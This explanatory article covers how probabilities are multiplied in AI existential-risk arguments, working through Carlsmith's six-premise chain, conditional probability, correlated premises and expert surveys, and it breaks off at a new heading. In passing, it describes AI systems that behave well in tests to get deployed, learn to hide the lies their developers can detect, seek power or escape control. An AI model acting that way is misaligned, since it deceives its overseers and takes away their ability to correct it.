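# Correlated premises and the multiplication of probabilities in AI risk arguments

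## What is an AI risk chain, and how is it multiplied?

An AI risk chain is a method for estimating the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, usually human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Someone who uses it breaks the argument for catastrophe into premises that must all hold for the conclusion to follow, assigns each premise a probability, and multiplies those probabilities to get the estimate. People often call the resulting percentage their "p(doom)".

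A chain is useful because it shows where people disagree. Two people who put the risk at 2% and 30% may find that they agree on five premises and differ only on the sixth. People still use this method. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, assigns a probability to each of eleven claims about AI and multiplies them to get a 42.22% chance of doom. The figure in the title is lower because the essay then gives a 60% weight to the far smaller estimates of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests.

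### Carlsmith's six premises

Much of the discussion starts from the chain in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith worries that AI systems that make plans will tend to find power useful for almost any goal, and that if their goals are wrong, they may take that power from humans. He asks how likely this is to lead, by 2070, to existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

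| Step | Claim | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that model accurately what gaining power would lead to | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
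| 4 | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with severe results (say, more than $1 trillion of damage in all) | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5 | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers practically all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith explains some of these numbers in more depth than others. The 65% on the first premise is his own forecast of AI progress, informed by colleagues' investigations and expert opinion. He does not argue for it in the report, and he invites readers to substitute their own. He gives the second premise 80%, leaving 20% for futures in which collections of specialized systems do the work and there is little need for a system that plans and is strategically aware.

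He is torn on the third premise. Current training methods search for systems that score well on some measure of behavior, and developers neither directly control nor understand the goals that result. But training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and ordinary testing should catch many bad systems before anyone deploys them. He doubts the fourth premise mostly because he expects the world to get warnings first, and because companies and governments will badly want to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. The fifth premise involves a much larger failure than the fourth, since a trillion dollars in damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far less than the whole species losing control. He admits he hasn't thought very much about the sixth.

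The running product also shows which steps account for the other 95%. Step 1 removes 35 percentage points and step 3 removes another 31, so together they remove about two thirds of the original 100%. Step 5, which sounds the most extreme, removes only 8 points because so little is left by then.

Carlsmith treats the 5% as a rough estimate. When he put low and high values into the steps, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate was now above 10%, but he left the printed step probabilities unchanged. Raising the two 40% figures to 56% and keeping the other four the same is enough to bring the product to 10.1%. A reader in 2026 who regards the first premise as practically settled can set it to 100%, and that change alone raises the product from 5% to 7.9%.

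Carlsmith (2025) gave his most recent figure in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a post about his move to the AI company. He put a "double-digit" probability on AI "destroying the entire future of the human species". He is still worried, probably more than in 2021, but this figure has no end date and he did not compute it from the six premises, so it is not a third estimate of the quantity in the table.

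### The probabilities behind the product

Whether it makes sense to multiply six numbers like these depends on what kind of probabilities they are. An everyday example illustrates the different kinds.

Suppose a commuter keeps a record of 100 mornings. It rains on 30 of them. The bus is late on 25, of which 18 are rainy and 7 are dry.

The *marginal probability* of a claim is its probability with nothing assumed about the other claims. Here it is 30% for rain and 25% for a late bus. The *joint probability* of several claims is the probability that they are all true. It rained and the bus was late on 18 mornings in 100, so the joint probability of rain and a late bus is 18%. The *conditional probability* of a late bus given rain, written P(late|rain), is the share of rainy mornings on which the bus was late, which is 18 out of 30, or 60%. On dry mornings the bus was late 7 times in 70, or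 10%.

Two claims are *independent* if learning that one is true doesn't change the probability of the other. They are *positively dependent* if the truth of one makes the other more likely. Rain and late buses are positively dependent, since seeing rain raises the probability of a late bus from 25% to 60%. Rain and cycling to work are normally *negatively dependent*, because each makes the other less likely.

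Suppose the commuter instead multiplies the two marginal probabilities and gets 30% × 25% = 7.5%. This is the *naive product*, which treats the claims as independent. Here it is less than half the correct figure, which uses the conditional probability for the second factor and comes to 30% × 60% = 18%.

The same thing works for longer lists. Say that on 9 of the 18 mornings with both rain and a late bus, the commuter also missed the first meeting of the day. Counting down from 100 mornings to 30, then 18, then 9 is the same as multiplying 30% by 60% by 50%, and either way the answer is 9%. The general statement is the chain rule of probability:

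P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

The proof uses the definition of conditional probability, by which P(B|A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A), and P(C|A and B) is P(A and B and C) divided by P(A and B). Substituting these fractions into the right-hand side cancels everything except P(A and B and C). Each additional premise adds one more factor of the same form, conditional on all the premises before it.

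The proof of the chain rule doesn't assume independence, so the rule holds for correlated premises as well as independent ones. It does require the conditions to have nonzero probability, since conditioning on them would otherwise mean dividing by zero. Independence is the special case in which each premise's conditional probability equals its marginal probability, and only in that case can a forecaster safely estimate each premise's probability separately.

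The order of the premises does not affect the result either. The commuter could start with the 25% probability of a late bus and multiply it by the probability of rain given a late bus, which is 18 out of 25, or 72%. The result is again 18%, even though late buses do not cause rain. Chains usually run from earlier events to later ones because people find conditional probabilities easier to judge in that order.

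So we can multiply probabilities in an AI risk argument even though its premises depend on each other, provided each probability is conditional on the earlier premises. Carlsmith marks every premise after the first as conditional on all the earlier ones, and in places the conditioning visibly changes his estimates. He writes of the fourth premise that the probability of serious failures "goes up a lot" once he conditions on the second and third, since those premises describe a world where people are building dangerous systems and are tempted to use them.

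In an appendix to the report, Carlsmith compresses the argument into three premises and leaves out the one about incentives. His probability that safe systems will be much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones then falls from 40% to 35%. He explains that an unsafe system is less likely to look attractive enough to deploy if there aren't strong incentives to build these systems at all. If incentives are strong with probability 80%, and the premise has a 40% chance when they are, then an overall figure of 35% requires a 15% chance when they are weak (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%). Only the 40% belongs in the six-step product, because that product already includes the probability that incentives are strong.

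The three numbers in the short version, 65%, 35% and 20%, multiply to 4.6%, against 5.1% for the six. This is a small slip, or at least a rounding, because the short argument drops a requirement, and dropping a requirement cannot make an outcome less likely. The half-point gap hardly matters, since the author regards small differences as noise, but it does show that the estimates are judgments made by feel, which the chain rule does not make consistent unless someone checks them.

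### All the premises, or the catastrophe?

Even a perfectly conditioned product has a narrow meaning. It is the probability that all the listed premises hold. It equals the probability of catastrophe only if no other route leads there. In general:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe, with all premises true) + P(catastrophe, with at least one premise false)

In Carlsmith's chain the sixth premise is the catastrophe itself, so the first term is the product, about 5%, and the second term adds to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also splits total existential risk into two terms, but at a different place. One term is the risk that passes through a specified civilization-scale catastrophe, and the other is the risk that does not, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human power.

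Carlsmith names several routes to takeover that his premises miss. Somebody might deploy a dangerous system by accident, even though deploying it never looked attractive. Somebody might build one out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to do so. Or a system that does not meet the definition in his first premise might seek power anyway. Each of these routes bypasses one of the first three premises. Routes that bypass the last three are hard to think of, because a takeover involves an AI doing serious damage and people losing power.

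Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases, which puts the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070 at perhaps 6% or 7%. That total excludes AI that gives power to the wrong people, harmful AI that does not seek power, and everything after 2070. Quoting the 5% as "Carlsmith's probability of AI catastrophe" therefore overstates what it covers.

He describes estimates built on his premises as "lower bounds" for this reason. The probability that all six premises hold logically cannot exceed the probability of catastrophe. But the 5% is only an estimate of that joint probability, and it can easily exceed the real risk if the step probabilities are too high.

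An argument like this one is *conjunctive*, meaning that everything on the list must happen, so the probability of disaster can't be higher than that of the least likely condition. In a *disjunctive* argument, any one of several conditions is enough for disaster, so the probability can't be lower than that of the most likely condition. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a short entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Carlsmith as its example of the first kind and Nate Soares, a prominent pessimist about AI, as its example of the second. The entry treats both as simplifications, since a real disaster might result from A and B together or from C alone. A risk chain covers the combination of A and B but leaves out C, which has to be considered separately.

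Superforecasters gave different answers on the same argument when the question was worded differently. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, reports the results of a project by the forecasting company Good Judgment. The forecasters gave a 1% chance that all six premises would be true by 2070. They also gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 and, if it did arrive by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying those two figures gives 2.4%. One would expect a higher number from this shorter chain because it has a later deadline and fewer conditions.

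The superforecasters' median answers on the six separate premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to about 0.2%. That is a fifth of the 1% they gave when they judged the same six premises together. Part of the gap may arise because a different person can be the median on each question, so the medians need not multiply to the median total. Another possible explanation, which Carlsmith had already raised in his original report, is that people may find it hard to imagine really learning that the earlier premises are true, and so treat the later ones as less connected to them than they are. Critics who think that chains of this kind produce estimates that are too low emphasize this explanation, and the superforecasters' survey included a question about it.

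The chain rule gives the right product if each probability is conditional on everything earlier in the chain, but it doesn't show whether a forecaster's numbers meet that condition. If a forecaster writes 5% next to "disempowerment", we can't tell from the number whether they first imagined a world where AI had already caused a trillion dollars of damage or just thought about disempowerment and wrote down a small number. Are the probabilities that people supply conditional in this way, and if not, how far off is the product, and in which direction?

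## What must each premise be conditioned on?

The probability of each premise must be conditional on every earlier premise being true, and on whatever we would learn about the world from finding them true. Someone estimating the probability of the fourth premise should picture the kinds of world in which the first three would come true. Those worlds probably differ from ours in other ways too, so it isn't enough to picture today's world with three facts added.

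Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes a statement of this rule by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who is known for his pessimism. Yudkowsky tells forecasters who reach a later stage to "assume that the world was such that every prior stage went through". As a procedure, it looks like this:

1. Assume that all the earlier premises have turned out to be true.
2. Ask what would most likely have made them true, and list the main explanations.
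3. Revise the probability of each explanation. An explanation becomes more likely if it would have made the earlier premises likely, and less likely if it would have made them surprising.
4. Estimate the next premise under each explanation, then average those estimates using the revised probabilities as weights.

The third step is an application of Bayes' rule, which follows directly from the definition of conditional probability. Schramm, in *Common mistakes in conditional logic*, a lecture from a probability course, gives the general identity. Applied to a possible cause of the earlier premises, it is:

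P(cause | earlier premises) = P(cause) × P(earlier premises | cause) / P(earlier premises)

Few people who write about AI risk do this calculation explicitly, and a rough mental version may be good enough. The second step is the easiest to leave out. Soares argues for that step in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, which also includes Carlsmith's replies. He thinks that if events have already followed someone's list through one or two surprising stages, some underlying force probably connects all the stages and will make the later ones more likely too.

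### A worked example: alignment is hard or easy

Suppose an argument for catastrophe has three premises: developers fail to make powerful AI systems safe in time, their tests miss the problem, and attempts to correct the released systems fail. All three depend on how hard *alignment* (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) is.

Suppose alignment is either hard or easy, with a 50% chance of each. Each premise has an 80% chance of being true if alignment is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. Within each case the premises are independent, so once we know that alignment is hard, learning that the tests missed a problem doesn't change the probability that corrections will fail.

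Each premise has a marginal probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so the naive product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%.

To get the correct answer, imagine 1,000 equally likely futures and remove those in which a premise fails:

| Premises assumed true | Futures where alignment is hard | Futures where it is easy | Total left | Probability that alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 50% |
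| First | 400 | 100 | 500 | 80% |
| First and second | 320 | 20 | 340 | about 94% |
| All three | 256 | 4 | 260 | about 98% |

All three premises hold in 260 of the 1,000 futures, so their joint probability is 26%, more than twice the naive product.

The four-step procedure gives the same answer. The first premise has a probability of 0.5. If it is true, the probability that alignment is hard rises from 0.5 to 0.8, because alignment is hard in 400 of the 500 remaining futures. The second premise then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the second premise is also true, the probability that alignment is hard rises to 320/340, or about 0.94, and the third premise has a probability of about 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.765. Multiplying the conditional probabilities gives 0.5 × 0.68 × 0.765 = 26%.

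The marginal probabilities don't show this dependence. Each of three tosses of a fair coin also has a 50% chance of landing heads. For the coins, 12.5% is the right probability of getting three heads, because seeing one toss land heads gives us no reason to change our estimate for the next.

The conditional probabilities rise along the chain but never exceed 80%. A fourth premise of the same kind would have a probability of about 79%. By then we would be almost certain that alignment is hard, but even if it is hard, each premise has a 20% chance of being false for reasons specific to it. Conditioning on the earlier premises makes later ones nearly certain only if the shared cause would make them nearly certain.

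Another way to handle a shared cause is to make it a premise. Carlsmith says in his replies to Soares that a good formulation does this. Here the first premise would be "alignment is hard", and the product would be 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 25.6%. The remaining 0.4% comes from the four futures in which alignment is easy and everything goes wrong anyway. Carlsmith warns against forgetting such cases. His example is Donald Trump's run for the Republican nomination. A forecaster might make "Trump is a really effective campaigner" a premise, but should still count the worlds where he wins even though he isn't one.

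### Common slips

The most basic mistake is to use a marginal probability where a conditional one belongs. If the forecaster in the example does this for every premise, they get 12.5%. If they condition the second premise on the first but use the marginal probability for the third, they get 0.5 × 0.68 × 0.5 = 17%. The mistake is easy to make with borrowed numbers, because a figure of 10% from a survey or prediction market is usually a marginal probability. It can be used for the fifth premise in a chain only if the truth of the first four wouldn't change it.

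Treating premises as independent causes a larger error when the list of similar premises is long. *Are we locked into p doom*, an essay by a participant in a project on the assumptions behind AI doom arguments, describes a tree in which the branch for an AI model's capacity had about a dozen parts, including its ability to reason. If danger required twelve such abilities and each had a 90% probability, multiplying them would give 28%. But a model that has eleven of the abilities very likely has the twelfth, so the probability of having all twelve could be much closer to 90%.

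A forecaster can also write "given the earlier premises" next to a number and still get it wrong, by conditioning on the wording of the premises and ignoring why they would be true. In the example, the forecaster would accept that developers have failed to make their systems safe but still think there is a 50% chance that alignment is easy. They would then give the next premise 50%, the same as without the condition. In the passage that Kaufman quotes, Yudkowsky suspects the statistician Nate Silver of doing this with Trump's campaign. He thinks Silver probably judged the later primaries using his original picture of Trump, instead of the picture he would have had after watching Trump win the early ones.

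Even premises that look unrelated can have a shared explanation. Carlsmith gives Soares the example of someone who predicts that you will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. At first, it is reasonable to treat these as separate coincidences. But if you then win the lottery, you should start to suspect that the predictor has some strange foresight, and worry much more about the lightning.

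A forecaster can also revise too far. If the first premise made ours certain that alignment was hard, they would give the other two 80% each and arrive at 32%. That is too high, because after one premise there is still a 20% chance that alignment is easy. A forecaster who imagines one vivid story in which the premises come true is likely to drop the less dramatic explanations, which still deserve some weight.

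Finally, a forecaster may condition each premise on only the one before it. In the example, the third premise has a probability of 0.68 if we know only that the second is true, so the product is 0.5 × 0.68 × 0.68 = 23%. The error is small because the example has only three premises, but each additional premise would add to it.

Conditioning on the latest premise alone is enough if the earlier ones affect the next premise only through it. Suppose rain makes a commuter miss meetings only by making the bus late. Once we know that the bus was late, we don't need to know whether it rained to estimate the chance of a missed meeting. But Carlsmith raises the probability of his fourth premise, that deployed AI systems seek power and do severe damage, because of both the second premise and the third, so conditioning on the third alone would leave out part of his reason.

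### Two checks on the numbers

The chain rule gives the same joint probability for every order of the premises, so a forecaster can test their numbers by swapping two neighboring premises and estimating the probabilities again. Only the numbers for those two premises can change, because every other premise is still conditioned on the same premises as before.

Carlsmith assigns 80% to strong incentives and, assuming those incentives, 40% to safe systems being much harder to build, which multiply to 32%. He lowers the 40% to 35% when he doesn't assume strong incentives.

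In the reverse order, the calculation starts with the 35% probability that safe systems are much harder to build. For both premises together to have a probability of 32%, the probability of strong incentives given that difficulty must be 32/35, or about 91%. A forecaster with Carlsmith's other numbers should therefore answer 91% to the reversed question. If they answer 80% because they remember that number for incentives, they have used a marginal probability, and their product falls to 28%.

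The other check compares the joint probability with the marginals. Even if we know nothing about how premises depend on each other, their marginals limit how likely they can be to hold together. These limits are the *Fréchet bounds*, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For n premises with marginal probabilities p₁, p₂, and so on up to pₙ:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

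The upper bound holds because the premises can't all be true more often than the least likely one is true. The lower bound holds because the chance that at least one premise is false can't be greater than the sum of each premise's chance of being false. The chance that all are true is therefore at least 1 minus that sum.

In the hard-or-easy example, the marginals add up to 1.5. The lower bound is max(0, 1.5 − 2) = 0, which is the joint probability if at least one premise always fails. The upper bound is 0.5, which is the joint probability if the three premises are always true or false together. The correct answer of 26% is about halfway between the bounds, but the naive 12.5% is also within them.

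The bounds are tighter when the marginals are high. For Carlsmith's 80% and 35%, the joint probability must lie between 15% and 35%. His 32% is close to the top, so incentives are strong in nearly all the worlds where unsafe systems are much easier to build and still look attractive. That fits his explanation that weak incentives would make an unsafe system less tempting.

To use this check, a forecaster has to estimate the marginals separately. If they put the conditional probabilities from their chain into the formula instead, the product will always pass, because the product of any set of probabilities falls within the bounds calculated from them. Suppose a forecaster's chain is 60%, 90% and 90%, for a product of 49%, but they give the third premise a probability of 40% when nothing is assumed. These answers contradict each other, since all three premises can't be more likely to be true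 together than the third is on its own, so the forecaster has to change at least one number.

Someone can pass both checks without having conditioned properly. A person who answers 50% to every question in the hard-or-easy example will get 12.5% in any order and stay within the bounds, even though they have treated the premises as independent, like three coin flips. To find the mistake, we would have to ask them how likely alignment is to be hard, first assuming nothing and then assuming that two of the premises are true.

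### How published questions handle conditioning

Carlsmith tells readers which premises to assume at each step, but readers still have to work out for themselves what would have made those premises true. He gives some of his own reasoning about this in his comments on the premises and in his chapter on how people might correct failures.

The fifth premise, the permanent disempowerment of practically all of humanity, is conditioned on AI systems having already done more than a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith expects warnings before failures that large, so in many of these scenarios people saw the warnings and didn't respond adequately, which is a reason to expect them to fail again. The damage could also have happened because AI capabilities grew too quickly for anyone to learn from smaller failures, which would also make it harder to regain control.

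But a disaster of that size could also lead to product recalls, new laws or an international ban, which is a reason to lower the estimate. Carlsmith points out that nuclear accidents contributed to large cuts in the use of nuclear power in countries like the US. He settles on 40%, while saying that things would be "looking dire" by then.

Soares expects less from a warning. He argues that if governments can't ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them, they are unlikely to restrain a profitable AI industry. Carlsmith finds the comparison fairly compelling, but he thinks the world would react very differently if a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it. Soares partly agrees, but he doubts that we will see an AI capable of so much harm but not of defeating humanity. They disagree about what kind of world we would be in after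 a large failure, and readers couldn't have learned that from a bare 40% on the fifth premise.

Good Judgment's survey checked whether the superforecasters had conditioned properly. According to *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, it asked them to compare the product of their step probabilities with the probability they would have given directly to a catastrophe in which all six premises are true, and to say which was higher. This test is useful because a large gap means that something is wrong, but it can't show which step is responsible, and the direct estimate may be the less accurate of the two.

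A more recent attempt, *We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues, 2026), presents an interactive tree on which users enter their own probabilities. It comes from AI Safety Camp, a program for team research projects. At each fork, users divide possible worlds into two kinds, such as worlds where most of the danger comes from a single AI and worlds where it comes from several. They then enter how likely each kind is and how likely the catastrophe is within it, written P(E|A).

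The tree requires conditional probabilities. The second *We made a map of the doom debate* post explains that the probabilities at a fork must add up to 100% given the assumptions of that node and its parents. A user who reaches the third fork is therefore meant to condition on the whole path that led there.

The display takes care to read. Suppose a user gives 70% to worlds where AI makes a catastrophe more likely, 60% to a single dominant AI within those worlds, and 20% to a catastrophe if both are true. The main number at the single-AI node is 8.4%, the joint probability of all three. The number below it, 12%, is the probability of a single dominant AI and a catastrophe, given that AI makes a catastrophe more likely. Neither number is the 20% the user gave, which is the probability of a catastrophe given both that AI makes one more likely and that there is a single dominant AI.

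The second post also calls the branches "independent and mutually exclusive". In probability theory, two possible events can't be both, because learning that one has happened reduces the probability of the other to zero. The team evidently means that the branches don't overlap. The wording doesn't affect the arithmetic, since the tree adds the risks from different branches and never multiplies them.

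A bigger difficulty is that the basic tree has no fork for how hard alignment is. One reader objected in a comment on Herrington and colleagues' post that it also leaves out how quickly AI capabilities will grow and how likely governments are to take the risk of extinction seriously. Users have to average over these possibilities in their heads, with weights that fit the branch they are on. For example, a sudden jump in capabilities is one way for a single AI to become dominant, so users on the branch where that happens should think a sudden jump more likely than they did at the start. If they keep their original view of how fast AI will progress, the number they enter for P(E|A) will not be conditioned on A.

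## What could make several premises true together?

To estimate how likely a premise is given the earlier ones, a forecaster has to ask what would have made the earlier ones true. For AI risk, the main candidates are that advanced AI arrived early, that alignment turned out to be hard, that capabilities jumped suddenly, or that developers raced each other while nobody could restrain them. Any of these would change the probability of several premises at once. Some premises, if true, also make others less likely.

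### Common causes and direct causes

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach explained how shared causes work in *The Direction of Time* (1956). Suppose A and B happen together more often than they would if they were independent. By his principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) sets it out, either one of them causes the other or both have an earlier *common cause*, C, which meets four conditions:

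P(A and B|C) = P(A|C) × P(B|C)

P(A and B|not C) = P(A|not C) × P(B|not C)

P(A|C) > P(A|not C)

P(B|C) > P(B|not C)

The first two lines mean that A and B are independent once we know whether C happened. Reichenbach's term for this is that C *screens off* A from B. The last two mean that C makes both A and B more likely. Some algebra on the first two lines gives the exact error in the naive product:

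P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B) = P(C) × P(not C) × [P(A|C) − P(A|not C)] × [P(B|C) − P(B|not C)]

If C raises both probabilities, both brackets are positive, so the dependence is positive too. If C raises one and lowers the other, the dependence is negative.

Reichenbach's own example is a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady usually eat together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the restaurant serves them tainted food. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill if the food is tainted and a 10% chance otherwise, which comes to 17% overall. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights. The correct figure is 7.3%, and the formula gives the difference as 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 4.4 percentage points. But if we know that the food was fine, learning that he is ill doesn't change the probability that she is.

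If she caught the illness from him instead, his illness would be a direct cause of hers, and keeping him healthy would protect her. But if the food is the cause, sending him to eat elsewhere leaves her just as likely to fall ill.

Carlsmith's chain contains both kinds of link. Strong incentives are a direct cause of deployment, since some people will release a system they have doubts about if the reward is large enough. The difficulty of alignment is a common cause of unsafe systems and failed corrections, as in the earlier worked example. Both enter the chain rule through the conditional probabilities, but they call for different remedies. Weaker incentives would make deployment less likely, but patching one unsafe system would do little to help the next correction succeed if alignment were still hard.

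Premises can also depend on each other without a causal link. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dartboard with a small circle inside a larger one. A dart that hits the small circle must also hit the large one, but it would be odd to say that one hit caused the other. Carlsmith's later premises overlap in this way. AI systems can't permanently disempower humanity by seeking power without also doing severe damage, so his fifth premise can't be true unless his fourth is. Multiplying the marginal probabilities of those two premises would count the severe damage twice.

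### Four candidate causes

The table shows how each possible cause would affect Carlsmith's first five premises. Most of the reasons come from Carlsmith, who discusses them under each premise separately.

| If this is true | Advanced AI by 2070 | Strong incentives | Safe systems much harder to build | Severe failures after deployment | Humanity loses power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI arrives early | Raises | Little effect | Raises | Raises | Mostly raises |
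| Alignment is hard | Little effect | May lower | Raises, unless the flaws are obvious | Raises, unless warnings deter deployment | Raises |
| Capabilities jump suddenly | Raises | May raise | Raises | Raises | Raises |
| Developers compete and institutions are weak | Raises | Raises | Raises | Raises | Mostly raises |

#### Early arrival

If advanced AI arrives in 2035, the first premise comes true decades before its 2070 deadline, and researchers will have had less time to learn how to make such systems safe. Writing in 2021, Carlsmith counted the 50 years until 2070 as a reason to doubt that safe systems would remain so much harder to build than unsafe ones.

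The earlier advanced AI arrives, the more time there also is for the other premises to come true before the estimate's deadline. If it arrives in 2065, only five years remain for people to deploy it, for it to fail badly and for humanity to lose control. But an early arrival could also make takeover harder. Carlsmith expects automated factories, laboratories and weapons to be easier for an AI to take over than ones that need human workers, and there would probably be fewer automated ones if AI arrived early.

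Uncertainty about timelines makes the premises positively dependent. Long timelines make advanced AI by 2070 less likely and leave more time for safety work, and both effects lower the risk by 2070. Suppose fast and slow timelines are equally likely. With fast timelines, there is a 95% chance of advanced AI by 2070 and a 50% chance that safe systems are much harder to build when it comes. With slow timelines, the chances are 35% and 20%. The averages are 65% and 35%, which multiply to about 23%. The correct joint probability is 0.5 × 95% × 50% + 0.5 × 35% × 20%, or about 27%.

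Experts do seem to think that speed and risk go together. The evidence is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which gives results from a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public surveyed between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The institute asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

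| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The risk by 2050 or 2100 is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, and the risk by 2030 is about twelve times as high. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. The median expert attributed about 67% of global catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario, against roughly 30% in the slow one, so the experts don't seem to have treated the rapid scenario as more dangerous in every way.

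The slow scenario covers worlds where advanced AI arrives in 2040 and worlds where it never arrives, so part of the fivefold difference comes from whether dangerous AI exists at all rather than when it arrives. If half of the slow worlds had no such AI by 2100, and therefore none of this risk, the other half would need a 4% risk to give an average of 2%. The rapid worlds would then be only two and a half times as dangerous as the slow worlds that do get advanced AI.

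The question also differs from Carlsmith's, since it excludes a takeover that killed few people and could include a terrorist attack using AI. The institute's summary gives medians but not the number of respondents. The experts were judging scenarios nobody has lived through, so the survey is evidence of what they believe about the link, which is weaker than evidence that the link exists.

We can also estimate how likely it is that a catastrophe, if one happened, followed rapid AI progress. According to *Introducing LEAP*, experts on average gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. If all other worlds had the slow scenario's 2% risk by 2100, rapid worlds would account for about 60% of the catastrophes. The share should be lower, because worlds with moderate progress probably have a risk above 2%. The calculation is also rough because it combines an average from one survey with medians from another.

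#### Hard alignment

Carlsmith gives several reasons why alignment might be harder than making other technologies safe. People may be unable to predict a system that reasons better than they do. The system may behave well in tests because good behavior gets it deployed. Its failures could also spread, like an engineered virus escaped from a laboratory, while the damage from a collapsed bridge stays in one place.

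The same difficulties would make repair harder. If developers penalize a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. They would then see fewer lies and might think they had fixed the problem. Other safety techniques could also share failure modes. People might try to defend themselves with well-behaved AI, but if making AI safe greatly reduces its performance, their systems would be weaker than the ones they were fighting.

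If alignment is hard, the sixth premise, that losing power would be an existential catastrophe, is also more likely to be true. One of the few reasons for hope after a takeover is that the AI systems might share some of our values, and hard alignment makes that less likely.

The difficulty of alignment has less effect on the second premise, which concerns incentives to build the systems. Carlsmith gives the example of a world where people want tables but can only make flammable ones. They would still have an incentive to make them, even though everyone would prefer safe tables. The second premise becomes less likely only if alignment problems make the systems useless.

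#### Sudden jumps

Sudden jumps in AI progress are a separate possibility from early arrival, because AI could arrive early and improve gradually, or arrive late and improve very quickly. Carlsmith also distinguishes several kinds of jump: fast progress, progress faster than past trends would predict, progress that leaves one developer far ahead of everyone else, and AI speeding up its own development. He thinks catastrophe is possible without any of these.

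A jump in capabilities would connect the later premises mainly by removing the time between them. There may be few of the warnings that Carlsmith expects before a trillion-dollar failure, and little time to act on them. He also says that if progress is slow, a failure of that size is less likely to grow into a complete loss of human control. With rapid progress, a lead of a few months could become a large advantage for a company, or for an AI system that had escaped control. That might give developers a stronger incentive to reach those capabilities first.

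There is no direct evidence for this argument yet. The institute's survey can't separate the effects of a jump from those of early arrival, because in its rapid scenario AI both reaches a very high level and does so by 2030.

#### Competition and weak institutions

Developers who fear falling behind have a stronger incentive to build advanced AI and less time to make it safe. If one takes more risk to get ahead, the others are under pressure to do the same. As more groups become able to build such systems, the chance that at least one of them is careless or overconfident also rises.

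Weak institutions can cause failures both before and after deployment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes preventing a catastrophe from recovering afterwards, but warns that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both. A government that was too slow to stop a dangerous release might well be too slow to contain the damage.

Competition could also help humanity keep some power, if rival AI systems restrain each other. But Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are at our mercy even though no single human rules the world, so people could lose power to many competing systems as well as to one.

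Evidence from other industries is mixed. Carlsmith notes that drug companies gain a lot by being first to market but haven't abandoned safety, possibly because of regulation and legal liability. With climate change, governments have failed to make polluters pay the full cost of their emissions. Competition therefore seems most dangerous when rules are weak.

#### Several causes at once

The four causes can affect each other. Competition may bring advanced AI sooner, and rapid progress may weaken institutions. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the world's ten largest economies to stay about the same through 2040, but gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies in the group would become authoritarian if AI progress is rapid. This is only indirect evidence, because an authoritarian government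 isn't necessarily bad at controlling AI.

When premises share two causes, knowing whether one is present doesn't remove all the dependence between the premises. Suppose hard alignment and intense competition each have a 50% chance, independently. Two premises each have a 90% chance of being true if both causes are present, 50% if only one is, and 10% if neither is. Once we know that alignment is hard, each premise has a 70% chance, so treating them as independent gives 49% for the pair. The correct figure is 53%, because both premises still depend on competition. A forecaster who has made "alignment is hard" a separate premise therefore still needs to condition the later premises on each other.

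This section is about correlation between the premises themselves. Correlation between forecasters' answers is a separate problem, which can arise, for instance, because some people are more pessimistic than others about everything.

### When one premise makes another less likely

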